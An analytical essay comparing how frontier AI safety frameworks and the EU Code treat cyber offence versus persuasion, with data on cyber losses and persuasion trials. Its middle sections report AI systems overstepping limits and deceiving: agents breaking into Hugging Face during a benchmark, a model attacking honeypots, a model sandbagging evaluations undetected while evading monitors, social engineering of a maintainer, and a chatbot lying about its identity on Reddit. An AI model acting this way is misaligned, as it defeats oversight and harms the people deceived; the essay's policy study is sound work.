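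By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral had signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The blank entries for Microsoft, Amazon and xAI in the table are a little misleading, because these companies left manipulation out of their own frameworks but have agreed to assess it for any model that falls under the chapter. Meta still has to comply with the AI Act, though it can choose another way to show that it does.

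The duties took effect for new models on 2 August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the European Commission could begin enforcing them only a year later, with powers that include demanding information, accessing models and recalling them. Developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. Enforcement has had little time to show how thorough an assessment of manipulation must be.

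The Code may also have influenced Google DeepMind, which added its manipulation threshold ten weeks after the final text appeared. Google DeepMind (2025) credited the update to work with experts in industry, academia and government, lessons from earlier versions and evolving best practice. It didn't mention the Code, but in version 3.0 it promised to review regularly whether the framework is adequate for managing "systemic risk", the AI Act's term, so it probably had European law at least partly in mind. European law can't fully explain the interest in manipulation, though, because Shanghai AI Laboratory set red lines for large-scale persuasion in the same month as the Code and had no evident need to satisfy European regulators.

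### OpenAI's framework for regulators

In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the requirements of the EU Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The framework covers cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation, so persuasion returned to a published OpenAI safety framework thirteen months after version 2 dropped it. Harmful manipulation, as OpenAI describes it, includes influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes.

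The framework also sets a much lower bar for harm than version 2, which set it at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. That test comes from California's law. A riot that killed 60 people after a manipulation campaign could meet it if the model materially contributed, but would fall well short of the old bar. A cyberattack still fits the words "single incident" better than a campaign that changes public opinion over several months.

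OpenAI treats the two subjects very differently once it has named them. For cyber offence it defines three tiers:

- **Tier 1** covers a model that offers no more than public resources do, or that gives material technical help with known methods of attack.
- **Tier 2** covers a model that substantially helps small organisations by removing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. OpenAI took most of the wording from the High threshold in its Preparedness Framework.
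- **Tier 3** repeats the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold almost word for word.

OpenAI lists no tiers under harmful manipulation, although it says "this risk tier" may change substantially. It estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three risks, but is still in the early stages of developing an approach to manipulation, which it calls exploratory because the area is so new.

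OpenAI decides whether to release a model partly by reviewing the tiers for each risk, adding a safety margin and judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. It can't take the same precaution with manipulation until it decides what level of ability would be worrying.

The newness of the field doesn't justify having no tiers for manipulation. OpenAI wrote three tiers for loss of control, with examples, even though it calls most of them exploratory and expects that they may change substantially. Tier 2, for example, includes a model that can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests. OpenAI could have written provisional tiers for manipulation too, perhaps starting from the four levels in its own beta framework.

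OpenAI also argues, more convincingly, that many manipulation risks, such as influence operations, "are best addressed through system level mitigations, such as post-deployment monitoring", instead of tests before release. A single persuasive message from an influence operation may look just like one from an honest campaigner. The evidence of an operation may instead be a group of linked accounts producing similar material under false identities. A company can see some of that activity on its own service after release, but no test of the model could reveal it beforehand.

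Monitoring might catch the people running a campaign, but a test could show OpenAI that its next model will make such campaigns much more effective. OpenAI also can't monitor a stolen model running elsewhere. And monitoring for coordinated accounts would miss a model that manipulated its users one at a time, with no outside campaign behind it. OpenAI seems to allow for some of these limits. In one passage it says that "many" manipulation risks are best handled through monitoring and similar measures, and in another it says that these risks "may be" best handled that way.

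To guard against hacking, OpenAI tests models for cyber skills before release and relies on threat intelligence, automated detection and investigations afterwards. Google DeepMind likewise combines its manipulation threshold with monitoring after release. The argument therefore supports investing heavily in monitoring, but it doesn't show that OpenAI should do without a persuasion threshold.

### How the comparison bears on the explanations

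The kind of harm seems to matter more than the amount in explaining why persuasion was left out. OpenAI lowered its bar for harm by a factor of hundreds in financial terms and still wrote no tiers for manipulation. Anthropic's voluntary policy, which reserves "catastrophic" for harms on an even larger scale, leaves out hacking as well. OpenAI and Meta defined their criteria around catastrophic, irreversible outcomes, and both kept cyber and left persuasion out. The EU, which also set out to protect democracy and fundamental rights, included both cyber and persuasion.

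The explanation that persuasion is hard to measure has better support. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have each described manipulation or persuasion as an immature or poorly understood area, and none of them has described hacking in the same terms. The difficulty of measurement explains why a company would hesitate to let a manipulation score delay a release. It doesn't explain why the company would have no threshold at all, since Google DeepMind wrote one while admitting that the research was at an early stage.

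The clearest pattern is at Anthropic and OpenAI, which each wrote one framework for regulators and another for themselves. Both companies name manipulation only in the one for regulators. The models and the state of the science are the same for both frameworks, so legal requirements are the most obvious difference. This suggests that without European law, most American developers' frameworks would leave out manipulation. The pattern is more mixed for hacking, which OpenAI includes in both of its frameworks and Anthropic includes only in the one for regulators.

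The frameworks give little direct evidence that companies avoided persuasion because of free speech concerns. Google DeepMind justifies moderate security on the grounds that harm is slow and social defences exist, and OpenAI says it has no tiers because the field is new and monitoring is valuable. Companies may have worried about political speech and preferred not to say so publicly, but the EU's narrower category shows that regulators can ask developers to assess manipulation without asking them to restrict persuasion in general.

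## Is cyberattack a more severe risk than persuasion?

Hacking fits OpenAI's criteria better than persuasion does because an engineer can trace how a single attack might reach the company's threshold for severe harm, and the damage would occur within hours or days. No known cyberattack has come close to that threshold. Persuasion could also do enormous harm, but usually only after many other people had made their own decisions, which takes time and gives someone a chance to intervene.

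### From an exploit to mass harm

OpenAI's plausibility criterion requires a causal path to severe harm. For hacking, that path starts with a flaw in widely used software that its maker doesn't know about. An attacker writes code to exploit the flaw and takes over a machine, then either gains wider permissions and moves through the network or releases a program that spreads by itself. The attacker then wipes or encrypts data, or sends commands to equipment such as generators and pumps. People die if power, water or hospital systems stay down for long enough.

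OpenAI's Astra model has completed the early steps of an attack in tests. In one expert assessment, OpenAI found that Astra could chain together flaws in a well-protected browser so that opening a single file let it run commands on the computer running the browser. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-protected operating system. These results don't show that a model could keep a power station offline, which requires knowledge of industrial equipment, or that anyone with access to the model would want to.

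One break-in can lead to harm at many organisations because so many run the same software. An exploit that works on one machine will usually work on every machine with the same flaw, while a persuasive message has to work on each person separately. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers noted that companies' losses tend to happen together because they share weaknesses. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the British and American governments attributed to the Russian military, spread from a Ukrainian software firm to businesses around the world. It closed ports and cost the shipping company Maersk alone $300 million, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018).

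### What cyberattacks have cost

The White House put the total damage from NotPetya at $10 billion. Tom Johansmeyer of the University of Kent, who has compiled loss estimates for 24 major cyber events since 1998, calls this the standard figure (Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*). OpenAI's threshold is "hundreds of billions of dollars", which must mean at least $200 billion. NotPetya's damage was about 5% of that. *Cyber Attacks in Perspective*, from the Irregular Warfare Initiative, gives an inflation-adjusted figure of $11.9 billion, or about 6%.

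The White House was probably also wrong to call NotPetya the most expensive cyberattack in history. Nine other events in Johansmeyer's data cost at least as much. Verisk's *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?* puts the ILOVEYOU worm of 2000 at $15 billion. According to The Loop's *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks*, SoBig in 2003 and MyDoom in 2004 each cost more than 0.3% of American GDP, or roughly $35 billion at the time.

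The table compares these attacks with several disasters that insurers and researchers have modelled.

| Attack or scenario | Estimated loss | Compared with $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | $4 billion | 2% |
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion | 5% |
| ILOVEYOU, 2000 | $15 billion | 8% |
| SoBig, 2003, and MyDoom, 2004 | Over about $35 billion each | Over about 17% each |
| Modelled failure of a major cloud provider | $53 billion on average, up to $121 billion | 27% to 61% |
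| Modelled global ransomware outbreak | Almost $200 billion | Almost 100% |
| Modelled attack on the US power grid | $243 billion to over $1 trillion | 1.2 to over 5 times |
| Modelled attack on a financial payments system | $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion over five years | 11 to 80 times |

The historical figures are rough. Johansmeyer drew on 93 estimates from twenty sources, many of them popular lists of the worst viruses with no explanation of where the numbers came from, and he discarded outliers on his own judgement. But the shortfall is too large for ordinary errors to explain. A presentation published by Columbia University, *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* (2026), puts the losses from all cyber catastrophes since 1998 at about $350 billion after inflation, compared with $635.8 billion from natural disasters in 2024 alone. Cyber losses reached about $100 billion in only one year,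 2003.

There is also no clear upward trend in costs. According to an interview in War on the Rocks, four more recent events, including the attack on the American health payments company Change Healthcare, cost a combined $8–10 billion. One of the four, the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, was caused by a faulty software update, not an attack.

OpenAI requires a plausible threat model rather than a precedent, so cyber can meet its severity criterion even though past attacks have not done enough harm to qualify. OpenAI says in a footnote that developers may need significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized". This is sensible, since few people would drop biology from a safety framework because nobody has killed thousands of people with an engineered pathogen. Past losses from cyberattacks also come from a time when skilled attackers were scarce, and a capable model might remove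 that limit. However, anyone who accepts this reasoning for hacking must also accept it for persuasion.

Many smaller attacks could also meet the bar together. OpenAI's High threshold for cyber is mostly about the volume of existing attacks, and its definition of severe harm doesn't require a single event. The Council of Economic Advisers estimated that malicious cyber activity cost the American economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016. An extra $200 billion a year in losses caused by models would be roughly two to three and a half times that total. That would be a huge increase, but it wouldn't require anyone to bring down a power grid. If OpenAI counts the combined harm from thousands of separate break-ins, it should do the same for frauds that rely on persuasion.

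### A modelled attack on the power grid

*Business Blackout* (2015), a report by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, models a cyberattack that cuts power to 93 million people in fifteen American states and Washington, DC. The estimated loss to the American economy is $243 billion, rising to more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. Lloyd's also expected deaths to rise as health and safety systems failed, water pumps stopped and transport broke down.

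The attackers in the Lloyd's scenario want to cause serious disruption without starting an all-out war, so they target New York and Washington. *Business Blackout Appendix 2* (2015), which explains the method, puts the region's peak demand at 194,000 megawatts and calculates that an outage would begin only after attackers had removed more than 18,000 megawatts of generation. According to Fortune (2015), they disable 50 of almost 700 generators in the basic version and 100 in the trillion-dollar version. The region goes without 13.5% of its electricity over 30 days in the mildest version and 49.4% in the worst.

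Lincoln Daily News' *Cyber attack on U.S. power grid could cost economy $1 trillion* reports that Lloyd's described the attack as technologically possible and within the once-in-200-year probability that insurers should prepare for. The appendix describes the scenario more cautiously, as a hypothetical stress test that "does not predict any catastrophes", and notes that researchers have rarely estimated the cost of very large power failures and tend to extrapolate from rules of thumb.

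The other models' estimates fall on both sides of OpenAI's bar. The cloud failure described in Bloomberg's *Global Cyber Attack Could Cost $121.4 Billion, Lloyd's Estimates* stays below it even at its worst. University of Delaware's *Concerted Global Cyber Attack Could Disrupt Global Economy* describes the ransomware outbreak, which hits 600,000 businesses within 24 hours and only just misses the bar. The payments attack in Lloyd's (2023) is far above it. Lloyd's gave the mildest version of that attack a 3.32% chance of happening over five years and the $16 trillion version 0.12%. But it also calls the mildest version a "1 in 30-year" event, which would mean about 3.3% every year, so it is unclear how likely Lloyd's thought the attack was.

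Johansmeyer finds such predictions hard to credit because they extrapolate a long way from very little data. Lloyd's also has a commercial interest in the subject, since its market handles more than a fifth of the world's cyber insurance premiums. The models are better evidence that a path to severe harm exists than of how likely anyone is to follow it. OpenAI's plausibility criterion depends on whether such a path exists. Engineers can check each step of the path in the grid scenario, such as whether attackers could reach 50 generators and whether losing them would cause a blackout.

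### How persuasion could cause large-scale harm

In its beta framework, OpenAI mentioned scams, targeted phishing and influence over elections among the dangers of persuasive models. Radicalisation and the recruitment of insiders are also possible dangers.

To cause a catastrophe through an election, a campaign using a model would have to produce convincing material, get it to enough voters in close races, and change enough votes to alter the outcome. The new government would then have to do something that killed thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, such as start a war. The campaign would take weeks or months, giving journalists, opponents and platforms time to respond. Even afterwards, it would be very hard to separate the effect of the model's messages from those of the economy, the candidates and everyone else's advertising.

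**Mass fraud** is the most direct route to OpenAI's financial threshold, because the victims' losses are themselves the harm, which doesn't depend on a government acting. But the losses would be spread across many people. If each victim lost $10,000, fraudsters would need 20 million victims to take $200 billion. Long before that, banks would see unusual payments and police would receive complaints. Investigators would also struggle to tell how much of the total was due to AI, since criminals ran the same kinds of scam without it.

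**Radicalisation.** A chatbot could befriend lonely or angry people and encourage them towards violence over many conversations. Most people who adopt extreme beliefs never attack anyone, and those who do usually need weapons, money or companions to kill on a large scale. If a model also helped an attacker make a biological weapon, OpenAI would already cover that danger in another category. An attacker will probably have had other influences too, so the model's share of the blame is uncertain.

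A model could recruit an insider by persuading an employee to hand over a password, install malicious code or copy an AI model's weights. Winning the employee's trust may take a while, and the result may look like an ordinary case of a disgruntled employee. But this doesn't require persuading millions of people, and the damage could be sudden. An insider at the right software company could give an attacker the kind of initial access that the NotPetya attackers had. The mass harm would then come from a cyberattack, so OpenAI's cyber category covers the attack but not the persuasion that led to it.

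Propaganda has accompanied wars and genocides that killed hundreds of thousands of people, while no known cyberattack has killed thousands. This is a good reason not to dismiss persuasion as a minor danger. But the propagandists usually had the backing of an army, a militia or a state, which a persuasive model would not provide. It is also hard to say how many people would have died without the propaganda.

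OpenAI's beta framework called persuasion at the Critical level "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". A model at that level could persuade almost anyone, so an attacker could target the few hundred people who run a country's army, central bank and secret services instead of trying to swing an election or reach the general public. This path to severe harm is much shorter, and it doesn't require the mass distribution that influence campaigns are said to need. The attacker would still need access to those people, many of whom have advisers, rivals and rules that stop them from acting alone.

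No one has shown that a model could reach OpenAI's Critical level for persuasion, whereas OpenAI already has a model at its Critical level for hacking. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, places current models somewhere between the median human and the median professional at persuasion. Linch gives more weight to AI's limited visible influence in the world than to its strong results in experiments. Still, a company writing a framework in 2025 should have considered what each ability could eventually do. Persuasion at the Critical level OpenAI defined would meet the severity criterion about as well as hacking does.

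### What would be new

The "net new" criterion compares a risk with what people could do using the tools of 2021. A state did $10 billion of damage with NotPetya without AI, so the new danger is that AI could let a small group do what once took a military unit. A model that only helped the same unit work a little faster would less clearly meet the criterion.

Persuasion can meet this criterion for similar reasons. Governments and criminals have long run propaganda campaigns and scams, but even a rich state in 2021 could not have held separate, well-informed conversations with millions of people at once. If a small group could use a model to run a campaign that previously needed thousands of employees, such campaigns would cost less and new attackers could run them. The criterion therefore gives OpenAI little reason to keep offensive cyber and drop persuasion.

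### Speed and repair

Hacking more clearly outranks persuasion on the last criterion, that the harm be immediate or irreparable. Malware can shut down thousands of businesses in a day, before most of them know they are under attack. Companies can repair many of the losses by restoring data and replacing computers, but the harm still meets OpenAI's criterion because it is immediate.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman questions how sudden the danger from AI-assisted hacking is. He considers cyber misuse fairly low-stakes when a developer runs the model on its own servers, because people would probably notice small-scale misuse first and the developer could then withdraw the model. On his view, hacking is more like persuasion, where having time to respond is one of the main reasons to worry less.

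His argument has limits. A patient attacker could use a model to collect exploits quietly and then use them all at once. The developer can't withdraw a model that someone has stolen. OpenAI also now treats a model acting without authorisation as a route to severe cyber harm, separate from malicious users. It paused some frontier training for two weeks after its own agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. A gradual rise in customer misuse would give no warning of such an incident.

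A swung election is the most plausible irreparable harm from persuasion. Voters can usually remove a bad government at the next election, and courts can sometimes annul a corrupt vote, but a government that won through manipulation could first pack the courts or rewrite the electoral rules. It could also start a war, which no later vote could undo. Persuasion therefore shouldn't automatically fail the criterion of irreparable harm.

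Irreparable harm alone doesn't show that persuasion meets the criteria, because the harm must also meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Someone who regards the permanent loss of democracy as a catastrophe in itself has good reason to find this definition too narrow. But under that definition, whether an election swayed by persuasion counts as severe harm depends on what the new government does, while a long blackout kills people and destroys wealth directly.

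### With the bar at $1 billion

The comparison changes when the threshold falls to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, as in OpenAI's framework for regulators. None of Johansmeyer's 24 cyber events reaches $200 billion, but 22 reach $1 billion. He included only events that cost at least $800 million and affected many victims, so the proportion can't be applied to ordinary attacks. But attackers were causing harm on this scale long before they had AI, so at this threshold the case for tracking cyber doesn't depend on modelled disasters.

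Persuasion also becomes a much more realistic concern. A fraud that took $10,000 from each victim would need 100,000 victims to reach $1 billion, instead of 20 million to reach $200 billion. One radicalised group could kill more than 50 people, and one recruited insider could do $1 billion of damage. The main obstacle is now the requirement that the harm come from a "single incident". A malware outbreak that hits thousands of companies in a day is plainly one incident. A fraud with 100,000 victims might count as one if a single group ran it with a single model, but a regulator could treat it as 100,000 separate crimes.

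## Is hacking skill easier to measure than persuasive skill?

Hacking skill is easier to measure because a computer can check whether an attack worked. To measure persuasive skill, researchers have to recruit people and ask their opinions before and after they talk to the model. Measurability is one of OpenAI's five criteria, so this difference could be part of the reason it kept hacking and dropped persuasion, but not all of it. Researchers have now run large trials of AI persuasion, and a big developer could easily pay for more. It is much harder to use changes of opinion in a paid trial to estimate the harm a model could do outside it.

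### How a program marks a hacking test

Most cyber tests are verifiable tasks, in which a program checks the result. For a capture-the-flag challenge, the program compares the string the model found with the correct one. For an exploit benchmark, testers give the model software with a known flaw, and the program checks how much control the model's exploit gains, such as whether it can make the software run any command the attacker chooses. Testers also build simulated networks, where the model starts with access to one machine and must reach a file or server on another. The program can log each stage, so a model gets credit for a partial attack.

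Building these tasks takes skilled people some time, but rerunning them takes little more than computing power. A developer can test every new version of a model on the same tasks, with as many attempts as it wants. Success against real software is also convincing evidence of what a model could do outside the lab, since an exploit that takes over a browser in a test will usually work on the same version of that browser elsewhere.

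A failure is less informative than a success, because the model may have had too little time, poor tools or a reason to hold back. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable AI agents appear and how fast the field seems to be advancing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to evade its monitors.

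Automatic marking can also reward cheating. A program that checks only the final answer could give full marks to a model that had stolen it. OpenAI looked into this after agents working on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym had broken into Hugging Face. It added "honeypots" to the benchmark's hardest tasks. These were tempting targets in the surrounding security systems that the model was not supposed to attack. Without its usual safeguards, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol targeted them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. A developer also has to contain a model that is good at hacking while testing it, which adds to the cost of a supposedly cheap test.

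Hacking looks easy to measure partly because these tests usually leave out persuasion, although real attackers often get in by deceiving an employee. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a model that went beyond its permitted scope during a cyber challenge that summer. Among other things, it used social engineering to get an open-source project's maintainer to accept malicious code.

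### Astra's perfect score

By September 2026, Astra had scored 100% on one of these tests, ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known vulnerabilities into working exploits. A perfect score sets only a minimum for a model's ability, so the benchmark can no longer show whether a later model is better.

OpenAI also worried about contamination, meaning that Astra's training data might have included the flaws, or even published exploits for them. So it built an internal version with 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra took control of the software much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and generated far less text. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which is good evidence of real skill because it couldn't have memorised them.

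OpenAI's internal benchmark, which covered 20 flaws in one piece of software, couldn't settle whether Astra was Critical. The threshold requires success against "many" well-protected systems, and no benchmark score translates directly into that, so OpenAI based its rating partly on the experts' assessment. Automatic tests provided much of the evidence, but people still had to judge which systems counted as well protected and how many successes were enough. The benchmark will also become less reliable because later models may train on descriptions of the same 20 flaws, so OpenAI will have to keep writing new tests.

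### OpenAI's early persuasion tests

Before OpenAI dropped persuasion, it tried to make persuasion almost as convenient to test as hacking. Its main test used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. OpenAI had its models reply to existing posts, and human raters scored the persuasiveness of these replies and real users' replies without knowing who had written each one. A model's percentile was the chance that a rater would score a random reply from the model above a random human reply.

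The test has several weaknesses. The raters judged how persuasive a reply seemed, but nobody checked whether it changed their own minds, and the person who wrote the original post never saw it. The test compared models with whoever happened to reply on Reddit, so even a very high percentile wouldn't show that a model could match a skilled campaigner. It also covered only single messages. The forum is public, so the models may have been trained on some of the discussions, a contamination problem that hacking tests share.

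A live experiment gave a different result. According to Linch, GPT-4o reached about the 78th percentile in a version of OpenAI's test, but when researchers in Zurich secretly ran the model on the forum itself, its accounts reached about the 98th percentile of real users. The model lied in its comments, posing in different ones as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor. Linch calls the experiment unethical but thinks the lying made it more realistic, since anyone using AI for illegitimate persuasion would lie too. The two percentiles aren't directly comparable, because one came from raters' scores and the other from how often forum users changed their minds. But they suggest that a laboratory test can understate how persuasive a model would be for someone willing to lie.

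OpenAI's other two tests had no human participants. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and tries to get money from a second model, which has been told it was given $100. MakeMeSay resembles the word game that Google DeepMind was working on in 2023, but with a second model in place of the unsuspecting human. A program can mark both games, but the language model playing the victim may be easier to persuade than a person, or resistant to different tactics. The result also depends on whether the tester counts the payments or the total amount taken. In the GPT-4.5 card, OpenAI noted that the model had often succeeded in MakeMePay by asking for only a few dollars, which could produce many payments but little money.

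Google DeepMind's later work gives a reason to distrust persuasion tests that use simulated people. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) found that their model used manipulative tactics more often in computer-generated dialogues than in conversations with real people, probably because the simulated participants behaved differently. They also point out that a manipulation attempt succeeds only if a person changes their view, which a benchmark without people cannot establish.

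### Trials against debaters and canvassers

An automated test can identify an argument that looks persuasive, but the argument's effect depends on who reads it, what they already thought and where they come across it. For this reason, a researcher from AISI called randomised controlled trials the gold standard in the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*. In these trials, researchers randomly assign people to talk to the persuader or to a control, so a difference between the groups' later opinions is probably due to the persuasion.

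Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used this method to compare AI with skilled people. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human who argued for it, without being told which, and then rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

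The table shows how far each group of humans moved opinion compared with the control, and how much further the AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Number | Humans' effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
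| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The human debaters, four of them world champions, had plenty of help. They chose the policy positions, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They matched the AI only when the researchers limited its messages to about 51 words, instead of the usual 294, and made it wait about a minute and a half before replying.

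This suggests the AI won mainly by supplying more information. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, but only about 12 under the limits. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well, and participants were bad at telling when their partner was making things up.

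In the fourth experiment, participants talked either to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a British firm that had spent seven years raising funds for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The experiment shows that AI can change what people do as well as what they say, but Linch reasonably doubts that decisions about such small sums predict larger decisions well.

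Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in September 2026. Among the 2,782 who answered the policy questions again, typically ten months after their conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. After about four and a half months, neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

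A single test can show both that a model out-persuades world-champion debaters and that most of its influence disappears within a year. A developer writing a threshold would have to decide which of these results matters more. The immediate effect matters for an election held the next day, but a slow campaign to radicalise someone would depend on the lasting effect, or on whatever builds up over repeated conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test repeated persuasion on the same issue.

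### Measuring manipulation

Trials of this kind cover persuasion in general, including honest argument. Google DeepMind's threshold covers only harmful manipulation, so Akbulut and colleagues at the company tried to measure something narrower. They used Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The topics were public policy, investment and health supplements, and the funds and supplements were fictional.

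Akbulut and colleagues divided participants into three groups. One group talked to a model that was told to use manipulative tactics to pursue a hidden goal, such as moving the participant's money into a riskier fund. Another talked to a model that also had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive and was not told to manipulate. The control group read cards that also favoured one side. The researchers then measured whether participants' beliefs had changed and whether they would act on them, for example by signing a petition, investing a bonus or giving up part of their payment for a trial of a supplement.

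The results depended heavily on the subject. On public policy, both versions of the model were better than the cards at changing beliefs and getting people to sign petitions, but telling the model to manipulate made no detectable difference. On investment, both versions got more people than the cards did to reverse their preference and put their own bonus at risk. On health, only the manipulative version got more people to reverse their preference, and the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening an existing preference. Participants in India also responded differently from those in the other two countries on most measures.

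Akbulut and colleagues also used a language model to check the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. The tested model used at least one in 30.3% of its responses when instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given a hidden goal but not told to manipulate. But it wasn't consistently more successful when it used these tactics more often, so developers can't rely on an automatic count of them to measure how well a model manipulates people.

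The trial also can't fully separate manipulation from honest persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues call their main measure "persuasive efficacy" because participants may have changed their minds in response to fair arguments as well as unfair ones. Google DeepMind warns in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in real life. The studies can show that a model changes beliefs more than a set of cards does, but not how large a change would count as "substantial" under the threshold, or how such a change would lead to severe harm.

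Ethics limits all of this persuasion research. Testers can let an unrestrained model attack a computer they own, but they can't let it ruin a volunteer's savings or talk someone into violence to see whether it can. Akbulut and colleagues could offer only small stakes and had to tell participants about the deception afterwards. Developers therefore find it harder to establish an upper limit on a model's persuasive ability than on its hacking ability, however much money they spend.

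### Would the effects survive outside the laboratory?

People in a persuasion trial have agreed to pay attention, unlike most voters. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides political persuasion into two steps: people have to receive a message, then accept it. Most experiments measure only the second step. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, thinks the first step is harder. He accepts that conversations with chatbots can move opinions by about ten points on a 100-point scale, as they did in a study of more than 42,000 people in the UK. But he expects the difficulty of getting and keeping people's attention to limit what such persuasion can do.

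A campaign in the 2026 American midterms gives some idea of the size of that difficulty. It used chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7% replied, according to *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026). If each person who replied moved by 12.9 points, the immediate effect that Hackenburg and colleagues found, the average shift among everyone texted would be about 0.2 points. This estimate is generous, because only 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, and none were paid to take part. However, it relies on data from one campaign, and CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns using such texts mostly to hear from voters and only sometimes to persuade them.

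Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of it, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in important races. Tadepalli argues that effective AI persuasion should have produced a late swing to the Republicans. But polls can be wrong for many reasons, and nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements. AI-generated advertisements are also a cheaper version of an old method and have little in common with the long conversations in the experiments.

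A field experiment gives better evidence of what happens when the persuader already has someone's attention. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people access to a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation moved it by 0.36, equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

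Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument. I find this convincing for the kind of influence they tested, since a chatbot that waits for users to bring up a policy has few chances to change their minds if they rarely mention it. Their conclusion is less reassuring about a chatbot that raises the subject itself, lies, or spends months befriending a lonely user before asking for anything. A one-point shift could also decide a very close election if one company's chatbot reached most voters. However, opponents might notice, and the experiment covered only one policy.

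Cost estimates give a more moderate picture of persuasion than either the laboratory results or the midterms. Simon reports that Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of persuading one voter with a language model at $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 by traditional methods. A saving of a quarter to a half would be useful to a campaign, but its costs would still rise with each voter it persuaded.

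Hacking tests also differ from real attacks, because real networks have staff who watch for intruders and companies repair flaws once they learn of them. But the exploit in the test is the same one an attacker would use, while a ten-point shift in opinion during a paid conversation might not occur among people with less interest in the topic, or last after they hear other arguments and have several months to forget. OpenAI asks for tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. Hacking tests clearly do this better than persuasion tests, and would even if persuasion trials cost nothing.

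### How many people would a test need?

A developer testing a new model would probably want to know whether it is more persuasive than the last one. Researchers can estimate how many participants they need in each group with a common rule of thumb:

participants per group ≈ 16 × SD² ÷ difference²

SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers are spread, and the difference is the smallest one the researchers want to detect. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or 15.7, rounded up. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't there, and the 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

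If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 28 points, a developer that wants to detect a 2-point difference between two models needs 16 × 28² ÷ 2², or about 3,100 people per group, and about 6,300 in all. Detecting a 1-point difference would take four times as many. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) used groups of similar size in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, which compared seven models with one another and with campaign advertisements. They had 19,145 participants, or about 2,700 per model, and found Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

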